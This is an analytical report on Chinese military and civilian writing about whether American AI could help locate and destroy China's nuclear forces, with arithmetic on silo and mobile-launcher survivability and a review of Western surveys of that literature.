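# Chinese strategic writing on AI and the survivability of China's nuclear deterrent

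## What does China's nuclear force need in order to survive a first strike?

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and still has a far smaller nuclear force than the United States or Russia. Under Chinese policy, the force exists to deter nuclear attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, which works only if some of the weapons survive the attack. For about a decade, Chinese military and civilian researchers have written about whether American progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could put China's ability to retaliate in doubt by helping the United States find China's missiles, destroy them, or paralyse the people and networks that would order their launch.

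Survivability is the ability of nuclear weapons, and of the command system that orders their use, to remain usable after an enemy's first strike. A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage has a second-strike capability. Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system by nuclear, conventional or cyber means. China's early leaders thought a small force would be enough because retaliating against cities takes very few weapons, while counterforce takes a great many accurate ones. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) quotes Premier Zhou Enlai saying in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and Mao Zedong telling the Soviet ambassador a year later that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany.

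Strategic stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or engage in an arms race, though many Chinese authors use the phrase more broadly. It tends to exist when both sides have secure second-strike forces, because striking first then gains nothing. If one side's force is vulnerable, the stronger side may see a chance to disarm the weaker, and the weaker may fear that it must fire its weapons or lose them.

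China's declared policy makes survival matter more. Since 1964 it has pledged no first use: it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. The government repeated the pledge, "at any time and under any circumstances", in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper of that November. A state that means this has to let the enemy shoot first. (It need not wait for the warheads to land, and Chinese writers call a launch in that interval an early warning counterstrike.)

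Outsiders doubt that China would keep its no-first-use pledge in every case. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule. Kristensen and colleagues, who track nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, nonetheless find little evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

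A small nuclear force can protect its weapons by hiding or hardening them, and it also benefits from whatever the attacker doesn't know. Destroying 95 of 100 missiles would be a brilliant success by ordinary military standards, but the attacker could still lose five cities to the remaining missiles. The attacker would also have to be confident of the result beforehand, without being able to rehearse the actual strike.

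### The size of the force

Kristensen and colleagues put the Chinese stockpile at about 620 warheads in mid-2026. Zhang gives about 290 for 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a table that they keep up to date, give these estimates for 2026:

| | Deployed strategic warheads | Deployed nonstrategic warheads | Military stockpile |
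|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 0 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,670 | 100 | 3,700 |
| China | 34 | n.a. | 620 |

Deployed warheads are either strategic warheads on long-range missiles or at heavy bomber bases, or nonstrategic warheads at bases with short-range delivery systems. The stockpile also includes warheads in storage, which make up nearly all of China's total. Even the figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is a cautious guess.

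The US Department of Defense counted Chinese warheads in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Air Force Times' *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025). That projection is open to doubt. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon extrapolated from growth between 2019 and 2023, and since 2023 it has omitted its earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. US forecasts have been badly wrong before, as when the Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994. China would need to add about 76 warheads a year to get from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it added only about 20 in 2025, as cited in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. China may well reach 1,000 anyway, since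 it probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for roughly that many.

No treaty limits the American, Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenals. New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026, although Russian officials said they would respect its central limits as long as Washington did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’* reports that the three countries' presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

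### Where the weapons are and what protects them

Mobile launchers, heavy vehicles that each carry and fire a ballistic missile, depend on hiding more than any other part of the force. In a crisis they can leave their garrisons, which satellites located long ago, and hide in tunnels or along mountain roads. The newer DF-31AG launcher has eight axles and drives better off-road, which gives an attacker more ground to search. Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible, even for a large nuclear power, to stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles while launchers sit in tunnels across vast mountain areas. Their judgement applies to today's sensors and weapons, and much of the Chinese writing on AI concerns whether it will remain true.

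China cannot hide its missile silos. Since 2020 it has been building about 320 of them for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles in three northern desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Each silo is protected by its concrete and steel and by its distance from the next one. Kristensen and colleagues measured that distance at roughly three kilometres, which means an attacker has to aim at each silo separately. The fields are also beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, which rules out one form of non-nuclear attack.

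The number of silos also protects the force. Suppose, for illustration, that one American warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo, so that two have a 96% chance. Targeting each of 320 silos with two warheads would take 640, well over a third of what the United States has deployed on its strategic forces, and about 13 silos would still survive on average. American planners might decide to target fewer silos, but they cannot safely skip any if they cannot tell full ones from empty ones. The number of full silos is very uncertain. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100, while Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though the satellites may have missed it. A silo that survives may also be unable to launch its missile. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that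 did not work properly, and covers that appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen that spring are consistent with a repair programme.

For most nuclear powers, the safest place to keep a deterrent is on missile submarines, which are nuclear-powered and carry nuclear ballistic missiles. China's six do not yet offer that safety. By one estimate, the first boats of their class, the Type 094, were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American or Russian missile submarines, though later boats are probably quieter. Their JL-3 missile can reach only the northwestern part of the continental United States, and only from northern Chinese waters. So in a war the boats would probably stay close to home in a "bastion" in the Bohai Sea or the South China Sea, where ships and aircraft would protect them from anti-submarine forces. From the South China Sea, they could not hit the continental United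 States at all. In peacetime, a boat in harbour is an easy target. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed none of the six at sea; four were at their base on Hainan Island and two were at a shipyard.

Bombers add the least to China's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that perhaps 20 H-6N aircraft have a nuclear role, each with one air-launched ballistic missile, all in a single known brigade. The bombers can shelter in tunnels in the mountain beside their base, which has an air defence site nearby, or take off if they have enough warning. They lack intercontinental range, however, so any that survived would threaten regional targets but not American cities.

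### A worked example

In a hypothetical attack on N missiles, let p be the chance that the attacker destroys any given one. For a mobile launcher, p is the combined chance that the attacker finds it, hits it before it moves, and uses a weapon that works. The expected number of survivors is N × (1 − p), and the chance that none survives is p^N. If missile defence stops half of the survivors, the average number that arrive also halves, and the chance that none arrives becomes (1 − (1 − p)/2)^N.

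| Missiles (N) | Chance of losing each (p) | Survivors on average | Chance that none survives | Arrivals on average, with defence | Chance that none arrives, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 1 in 38,000 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 1 in 23,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

Raising the attacker's chance of destroying each weapon from 90% to 99% cuts the expected number of survivors by a factor of ten. It also raises the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation from practically nothing to better than one in three, and adding missile defence makes escape more likely than not. This is why a small nuclear power worries about marginal changes that would hardly matter to a large one. It treats missile defence and counterforce as one threat because a defence that could never stop a full Chinese salvo might stop the few missiles that survive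 a first strike.

Neither side knows p, and each has reason to fear that its own advisers are too optimistic about it. An American president would worry that the true value is lower than they estimate, and a Chinese planner that it is higher. China can therefore be seriously worried about a disarming strike even when the United States is a long way from being able to carry one out.

The arithmetic also assumes that each missile's fate is independent of the others', which makes the defender's position look better than it is. Real launchers share garrisons, roads and radio networks, so their fates are linked. In an extreme case, there might be a 90% chance that the enemy has found a way to track every launcher and a 10% chance that it can track none. An average of ten out of 100 missiles would still survive, but the chance that none survives would rise from 1 in 38,000 to 90%.

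The most important thing all the missiles share is their nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3), which comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures through which a state decides on nuclear use and orders it. China's is highly centralized. Only the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs, can order a launch. Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages, which are day-to-day readiness, three rising levels of alert, a preparatory order with precise timings, and the formal order to launch. In peacetime, China keeps nearly all its warheads in regional stores or in a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains, and special units would have to bring many of them to the brigades by road or rail.

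These arrangements guard well against accidents and disobedience, but they are a weakness in a surprise attack, because a launcher that survives without its warhead or an order to fire can't be used to retaliate. If there were a 5% chance that the order never got out, the chance of no retaliation would be at least 5%, however many missiles survived. Kristensen and colleagues argue that an attack without warning is unlikely, and that a period of tension or conventional war would give China time to join warheads to missiles. That seems reasonable, but it depends on China's leaders recognising the danger and giving the order to disperse in time.

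### How large is a minimum force?

The State Council Information Office gave the fullest official answer in its 2025 white paper. It wrote that China keeps its nuclear capabilities at "the minimum level required for national security" and has never engaged, and never will engage, in a nuclear arms race. It described a "lean and effective" force meant to deter other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. It said China is improving the force's early warning, command and control, ability to penetrate missile defences, rapid response and survivability. It also criticised Golden Dome, the American plan for a global missile defence, without naming the United States. It included military uses of AI, along with outer space, cyberspace and missile defence, among the developments changing the balance between offence and defence.

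China has never said how large a minimum force is. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes China's policy paper as the country's most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, but one that only partly explains the build-up.

The worked example suggests that a fixed minimum would be hard to give, because the number depends on what the other side can do. To have ten survivors on average, China needs 100 missiles if p is 0.9 and 1,000 if p is 0.99. It needs twice as many in either case if ten are to get past a defence that stops half. Zhang sees the build-up as China applying its old standard, a reliable capacity to strike back, to a more dangerous adversary. Some American officials and analysts see a bid for parity or for the means to coerce China's neighbours. The warhead count alone cannot settle the dispute, because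 a minimum that rises with the opponent's capabilities could be almost any number.

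## Who writes about AI and nuclear deterrence in China, and how far do they speak for Beijing?

China's leaders have said very little in public about whether American AI threatens their nuclear force, beyond a passing mention of military AI in their white paper of November 2025. More detail has to come from Chinese researchers. Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent studies by military and civilian authors for an article of 23 November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his finding that military researchers fear American AI could make China's missiles easier to find and destroy. Buckley's article contains no official statement from Beijing, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out. How much it reveals about Chinese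 policy therefore depends on who these researchers are and who listens to them.

### Military and arms-industry authors

Much of the writing comes from inside the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's main research institute, the National Defense University educates its senior officers, and the National University of Defense Technology trains its scientists and engineers. All three answer to the Central Military Commission, which would order a nuclear launch.

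The Academy and the National Defense University also write the PLA's handbooks on strategy. The Academy published an edition of *Science of Military Strategy* in 2013, and the university published its own in 2015, 2017 and 2020. These handbooks deserve more weight than an article by a single staff member because they have an institution behind them. The 90-second estimate that made headlines in November 2026 came from two Academy researchers who were considering how far AI might shorten American nuclear decisions. Their affiliation does not make the estimate a PLA assessment, and a Taiwanese report, udn's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, describes it as a hypothetical scenario.

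Western analysts disagree about how much influence these authors have. Kaufman and Waidelich (2023), in *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, looked where possible for authors and institutions in a position to know or influence official views. They assume that such people represent at least one line of thinking with some traction in the PLA. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, does not claim that the authors he read have any influence. His position is easier to defend, because nobody outside China can show that a journal article influenced a decision.

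Editorials in the PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, carry the leadership's line, but the paper also prints signed pieces on future warfare whose authors speak mainly for themselves.

Many authors aren't soldiers. Of the 59 articles that Bresnick studied most closely, affiliates of the PLA or its academies wrote 20, engineers and researchers in the military industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in publications run by the PLA, the military industry or other government bodies, so the state has some influence over what even civilians publish.

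There is little official doctrine to check these articles against. The PLA calls building AI into military operations intelligentization (智能化), and the term "intelligentized warfare" appeared in the 2019 defence white paper. But Bresnick found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for such warfare and had kept its definitions vague on purpose. Senior officers who have spoken about AI have often described it as an opportunity. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, for example, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. He directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body and far outranked the researchers who write about vulnerable missiles.

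### Civilian scholars

Li Bin, a well-known specialist in nuclear deterrence, works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, wrote in 2019 about how China and the United States could keep a stable nuclear relationship with unequal arsenals. Other specialists work in Shanghai, at Fudan University and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank tied to the city government.

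These scholars are further from the weapons than Academy researchers, but they can be closer to diplomacy. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. The group's work helps inform official discussions, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Informing those discussions does not mean the scholars influence how many missiles China builds.

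Sun Chenghao, a civilian scholar at CISS, has come close to speaking for Beijing. He wrote to the New York Times that, in his view, the risks from American AI weigh heavily in China's strategic thinking. As udn quotes him, China has to assess whether the United States might, in an extreme case, use AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's retaliation. This is more direct than anything in the white paper, but it is one scholar's judgement, written for an American newspaper. Most of the other people quoted in press accounts of Beijing's fears are American analysts.

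China's leaders may not think as its experts do. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, points out that the two groups use the phrase "strategic stability" for different things. Many Chinese nuclear experts largely accept the Western meaning, but political leaders never have. They mean the overall state of the US-China relationship, and above all American willingness to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests". Most of the texts that Kaufman and Waidelich read used the narrow military definition, so a foreigner who read only the journals would misunderstand what Chinese leaders mean by the term.

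Xi Jinping gathered senior officials in July 2026 to discuss military uses of AI, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. The meeting shows that China's leaders are interested in military AI, but not that Xi shares the researchers' view of what it could do to China's missiles.

### What Western surveys have found

Several Western studies have surveyed this literature. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* and, later, a study by Bresnick. Kaufman and Waidelich wrote theirs for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Su and Yuan compiled an annotated bibliography, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), for the European Leadership Network, a non-governmental security group.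 *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) appeared in the journal *International Affairs*. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an analysis of the PLA's view of AI in March 2026.

| Survey | Chinese texts | Period | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 journal articles | 2016–2020 | AI's effect on military capabilities and strategic stability |
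| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them in detail | 2020–2022 | Obstacles to Chinese military AI |
| Kaufman and Waidelich | About four dozen publications | Mostly 2017–2022 | Deterrence, strategic stability and escalation |
| Su and Yuan | Annotated selection of articles and official papers | Up to 2023 | AI in command and decision-making, including nuclear |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 articles | Up to 2025 | The United States in Chinese views of military AI |
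| Buckley, as reported by Stanciuc | More than 100 studies | Recent | AI and nuclear weapons |

CSET found that Chinese experts expected AI to undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. They most often argued that it could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation, or reduce a country's ability to retaliate. The American systems that worried them were an anti-ship missile with AI guidance, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and programs for training and decision support. The list seems closer to a general survey of American military AI than to a worked-out plan for disarming China, since an anti-ship missile would be of little use against missile silos in the desert.

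Kaufman and Waidelich described a broader anxiety. The Chinese writers they studied think that China and the United States have had "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the two arsenals are unequal but neither side can prevent the other's retaliation, and that new technology is weakening it. Their summary lists the threats as conventional precision weapons, missile defence, and cyber and space operations. AI is not on that list, which suggests that it added to older fears and did not create them. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, likewise cites Zhang Yan of the National Defense University, who wrote in 2018 that long-range conventional weapons could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.

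None of the authors in the CNA study wanted China to match the American arsenal. Chinese experts said the vast majority of their colleagues and policymakers still supported no first use, though a small debate persisted over whether the pledge would always be enough. There was real disagreement over how large the arsenal should be.

Chinese authors also see uses for AI in nuclear forces generally. One text that Su and Yuan quote lists three: analysing intelligence, improving nuclear command, and making launchers more autonomous. Its authors include predicting where an enemy may deploy nuclear weapons as part of intelligence analysis. So they treat this as an ordinary use of AI, although the same capability alarms Chinese writers when the United States has it.

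The rest of the literature combines ambition with self-doubt. The writers Bresnick studied thought AI gave China a chance to catch up with the United States or pass it, but many feared that the PLA was still behind. They worried about poor military data, weak sensors, communications that might fail in a major war, and loose testing standards. Many also distrusted AI systems and feared that unreliable ones could start or widen a war. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, carries a report that similarly describes the PLA as fearing a "generational gap" with the American military while believing that it was close to overtaking the United States in AI.

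### Overestimating American AI

CSET also compared what Chinese experts wrote about American military AI with open-source reporting, and found that the experts tended to overestimate American capabilities. They sometimes cited outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment and of how US forces would use "intelligentized" weapons. CSET likened their discussions to Cold War fears of a "missile gap".

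In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful, fewer than the United States had. The mistaken belief still helped to justify a large American build-up.

A Chinese journal article is weak evidence that the United States can track Chinese launchers, since its author may be repeating an optimistic American forecast. But if Chinese planners believe an inflated estimate of American AI, they may build more missiles or shorten their response times because of it.

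CSET's finding has two limits. CSET compared the articles' estimates with public reporting, and a secret American programme could be more advanced than that reporting shows. The articles also stop in 2020. AI has improved enormously since then, and US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, now says openly that it wants AI to help its decision-making, as udn notes. An estimate that was too high in 2019 could be much more accurate today.

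Bresnick describes a US national security establishment that worries about falling behind China in military AI, much as the Chinese specialists he read worry about falling behind the United States. Both groups know their own programmes' failures in detail but see mostly the other side's announcements, so each could easily think itself behind.

### How much weight can the writings bear?

One reason to trust these articles is that most appear in Chinese, in specialist journals, for other Chinese specialists. Bresnick thinks the authors are unlikely to deliberately misrepresent technology to that audience. CSET read officers and engineers for a related reason. Sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk", meaning claims that have no consequences for the speaker, whereas an author who openly criticises the PLA may suffer professionally.

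Chinese experts can also benefit from admitting weakness, however. CSET found that they frequently cite the gap with the United States to justify faster research and more investment. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* opens with such a passage by Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence electronics company. After describing American research plans, Wang concludes that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI, an effort that would presumably bring the company some of the work.

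Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications. Such censorship probably distorts the picture further by favoring articles about the American threat. Officials have little reason to object to these, but an author who argues that the threat is exaggerated, or that the nuclear build-up is excessive, takes a larger risk.

Kaufman and Waidelich found that Chinese writing on deterrence draws heavily on Western theory, much of it from the Cold War. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose remarks on AI in the nuclear field follow a 2019 article by James Johnson, a Western scholar, in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. A Western academic can thus suggest that AI might undermine second-strike forces, PLA authors can repeat the idea, and a Western survey can then report it as a Chinese fear. The PLA authors may sincerely believe the idea, but repeating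 it does not show that anyone in the PLA has calculated the odds that China's own missiles would survive.

Chinese experts sometimes write and speak for foreign audiences too. Kaufman and Waidelich cite the report of a 2016 unofficial ("Track 2") dialogue between American and Chinese think tanks. In the report's interpretation, the Chinese were using the phrase "asymmetric strategic stability" partly to reassure Americans that China was not seeking parity. A researcher could also stress China's vulnerability in the hope of winning limits on American weapons. That motive is more plausible for Sun's letter to the New York Times than for an engineering paper on radar.

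Secrecy is the most serious limitation of the open literature. People who know how well China can hide its launchers, or what the Rocket Force would do if it lost contact with Beijing, cannot publish what they know. Bresnick notes that civilian authors probably have limited access to sensitive information, and even PLA authors may not know about the latest advances or have permission to discuss them. The literature is therefore weakest on China's actual war plans.

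The way Western researchers select texts adds another bias. Of the 130 articles in his collection, Bresnick picked the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Kaufman and Waidelich chose texts to capture a range of views and say their sample is not perfectly representative. The funders also have interests. The US Navy paid for the CNA study under contract, and the US State Department's arms control bureau funded Su and Yuan's bibliography. By Bresnick's count, Chinese strategists and academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles on AI and related technologies in war. A survey of a hundred or so texts on a chosen theme cannot establish what share of PLA authors worry about the survival of the nuclear force.

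Chinese officers, engineers and civilian scholars have themselves warned, in articles spanning a decade, that AI could threaten the survivability of China's deterrent. The government now also addresses military AI in its white paper on arms control. These authors appear to represent a substantial body of expert opinion, and some are close to the people who train officers and draft doctrine, but they have no authority to say what Xi would do in a crisis.

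Contract notices and satellite photographs depend less on what authors choose to publish. CSET has examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024, which record what the PLA was buying. Satellite photographs of the silo fields show part of its construction work.

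## Could AI help the United States find and destroy China's nuclear weapons?

To disarm China, the United States would have to find and track its mobile launchers and hit them before they moved. It would also have to destroy the silos and submarines at almost the same time, then shoot down any missiles China still launched. Chinese authors who fear American AI think it could help with all of these tasks, and that several modest improvements might together make a disarming strike possible even if no single one could.

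Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* (2019) that automatic target recognition, the merging of data from many sensors, and better guidance in a weapon's last moments of flight "may seriously weaken nuclear force survivability". She thought this mattered most for China and Russia, which rely mainly on mobile missiles. But she also called the technology "extremely difficult" to develop, and thought the two sides might trust each other more if each could watch the other more closely.

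Ding and Jiang (2025), two civilian scholars in Shanghai, are more alarmed in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*. They argue that AI helps American weapons get through defences, exposes China's launch sites and submarines, and strengthens American missile defence. In their view, this shifts the balance between attack and defence towards the United States and gives it a stronger motive to strike first.

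The most technical Chinese study of this question has little to do with AI. In *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, Li and Wu (2024) examine how the United States could reduce the harm from Chinese retaliation, either by destroying weapons before launch or by intercepting them afterwards. Li Bin is the Tsinghua University deterrence specialist mentioned earlier, and his colleague Wu Riqiang models nuclear attacks. They cover missile defence, submarine hunting, and satellite radar, and mention AI only in discussing unmanned vessels and in a closing remark about technologies to watch. In their account, the danger comes mainly from sensors and interceptors that Washington has pursued for decades, which AI might improve.

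Li and Wu also set American intentions aside and look only at capabilities, because they consider the argument over intentions endless. Glaser and Fetter (2016) give some idea of why. American officials had not said whether they accepted mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither country can prevent the other from devastating it. Chinese experts took this silence as a sign that "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship".

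### Finding a mobile launcher

Satellites that take ordinary or infrared pictures can locate a launcher but can't follow it continuously, because cloud or darkness may hide it. Radar works through both. Li and Wu worry about one kind of radar, the ground moving target indicator, which detects vehicles by their motion. It sends a beam to the ground and measures the frequency of the echo. Echoes from stationary objects return at the original frequency, while a vehicle driving towards or away from the radar shifts it slightly. The system discards the unshifted echoes, so it can't detect a launcher that is parked or driving exactly across the beam.

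American designs from around 2000 called for some 20 of these satellites at an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres. Each could detect a large vehicle up to 2,800 kilometres away. A satellite at that height passes over the ground at more than six kilometres a second, so a launcher would stay within range for about 13 minutes at most. Each time the next satellite took over, the launcher could be confused with another truck.

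The United States began its first such programme, Discoverer II, in 1998 but never deployed it, partly because a radar in orbit may need a very large antenna. It has since revived the idea, and Li and Wu reported in April 2024 that a prototype might fly in about a year. Aircraft already carry radars of this kind, but they would have to enter Chinese airspace and face China's air defences to watch launchers deep inside the country.

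AI could help when the sensors collect more data than people can examine. Ding and Jiang cite Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone video automatically, and researchers at the University of Missouri who trained a neural network to find suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. Tracking nuclear launchers is much harder than either task. An air-defence site is fixed and has a recognisable layout, while a mobile launcher looks much like other heavy vehicles from above and may spend most of its time under a roof or in a tunnel.

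Ding and Jiang's other examples are more relevant. They cite a 2018 Reuters report that the American military was using AI to help predict nuclear missile launches. They also describe stealthy RQ-170 drones that secretly drop ground sensors, and a computer system that combines the sensors' readings into a constantly updated picture of missile sites and patrol patterns. Their source for the drone example is a 2015 article by two American scholars, Austin Long and Brendan Green, so this part of the Chinese case draws on American academic work, as does some of the writing discussed earlier.

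A hypothetical calculation shows why the search is hard and why AI might matter. If an area held 100 launchers and a million other large vehicles, software that recognised 99% of the launchers and mistook one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a launcher would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles. Attacking everything on the list would take some 1,100 warheads, about two-thirds of the strategic warheads the United States has deployed, and ten out of every eleven would hit an ordinary vehicle. If better software cut the false alarms to one in 100,000, the list would include only ten ordinary vehicles. Analysts could shorten it further by following vehicles from known garrisons or looking for the support convoy that travels with a launcher.

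China can use decoys to lengthen the list of possible targets. Four hundred convincing dummy launchers would turn 100 targets into 500. A convincing dummy has to match the real vehicle in every way the attacker can measure, which may include its heat, radar echo, radio traffic, and the way its crew drives. An inflatable truck might fool a camera but not radar. AI is good at combining weak clues like these, so it makes convincing decoys harder to build.

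AI also gives the defender a new weakness to exploit. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that an opponent can feed a neural network misleading data that makes it misidentify objects with high confidence, or can corrupt the data it learns from. Engineers had only partial remedies at the time. If China could find a paint pattern that made the software identify a real launcher as a bus, it might not need decoy launchers that would fool a person. But it would have to guess what software the United States was using.

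### Hitting it before it moves

Horowitz and colleagues say today's nuclear deterrents survive largely because launchers and submarines are hard to find and track long enough for a weapon to reach them. They think machine learning could in principle make this easier, but caution that a disarming strike would need the targets' locations in real time.

Two delays add to the time a launcher has to move. The first is the revisit time, the gap between one look at a place and the next. The second is the time after the last look, including image analysis, the decision to fire, and the weapon's flight. The table below shows how quickly uncertainty about a launcher's position grows if it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and can go in any direction. It assumes, for illustration, that one nuclear warhead disables any launcher within four kilometres.

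| Time from last sighting to impact | Distance the launcher can cover | Area it may be in | Warheads needed to cover the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 25 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,030 km² | 100 |

The area grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts the number of warheads needed to about a quarter. Real roads would narrow the search, especially in mountains, where there may be only one way out of a valley. But an attacker would need extra warheads because blast circles overlap and leave gaps, and would also want some margin. With its deployed strategic warheads, the United States could cover hundreds of dispersed launchers if the delay were ten minutes, but not even 70 if it were 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

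Chinese authors have reason to watch apparently mundane improvements in data handling. Ding and Jiang cite US military-backed work at Carnegie Mellon University that used satellites, existing networks and AI to shorten a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A launcher covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes but only about 220 metres in 20 seconds. Software cannot shorten the weapon's flight in the same way, so the attacker would have to fire from closer in, steer the weapon towards a moving target during flight, or keep an armed drone overhead.

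The attack must also reach nearly all its targets at once, because the first explosions would warn everyone else. If a surveillance network had each of 100 dispersed launchers in view 95% of the time, and the gaps in coverage were independent, all 100 would be in view together only 0.6% of the time. That is about two days a year in total, in scattered moments that the attacker would have to recognise as they happened. Such a network would work very well for destroying most of an army's trucks, but would rarely allow a first strike that destroyed every launcher.

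### Drones, silos and the nuclear threshold

Some Chinese writers think swarms of drones could close the gap between finding a weapon and hitting it. *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Jamestown Foundation's journal China Brief, describes a PLA Daily opinion piece of 20 July 2021. The piece warns that swarms could get through layered air defences and strike first at missiles, bombers, command networks and early-warning systems. The attacker would then have "unilaterally assured destruction" (单方面确保摧毁). The phrase adapts "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

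The origin of the phrase is less clear than its later use suggests. China Brief attributes the passage to the PLA Daily, but its footnote cites a longer 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in *Foreign Affairs Review*. China Brief doesn't make clear which of the two contains the phrase. The newspaper piece is older, so if the phrase is in both, it probably appeared there first. Either way, it comes from an opinion column or a journal article, not from a PLA finding about its own missiles.

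Chinese sceptics doubt that the drone swarms would work. According to China Brief, they argue that drones with conventional explosives can't break hardened silos and have less range than ballistic missiles, and that launchers in mountain caves and submarines in the open ocean are too remote for drones to hunt down. China Brief cites only the *Journal of International Studies* from 2020 for these doubts, so it offers little basis for judging how widely Chinese experts share them.

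The sceptics are surely right about silos, which are designed to withstand nearby nuclear explosions, while a small drone carries only a few kilograms of explosive. Range is also a serious problem, since China's northern silo fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, and small drones have a much shorter range. But most of the targets in the PLA Daily's account are soft. A fragment can disable a launcher's tyres, a radar's antenna, or a radio mast. The two sides are therefore partly discussing different targets, and the swarm argument is most plausible for launchers parked in garrisons and early-warning radars.

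Two operations in June 2025 provided some evidence for the argument. Ukraine damaged Russian strategic bombers on their airfields with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on trucks, so the drones did not have to fly far. Israel's Operation Rising Lion combined intelligence, covert action and air power to reduce Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* concludes from these operations that mobile forces now face a rapidly changing threat, and that China's reliance on silos leaves it more exposed than its warhead count implies.

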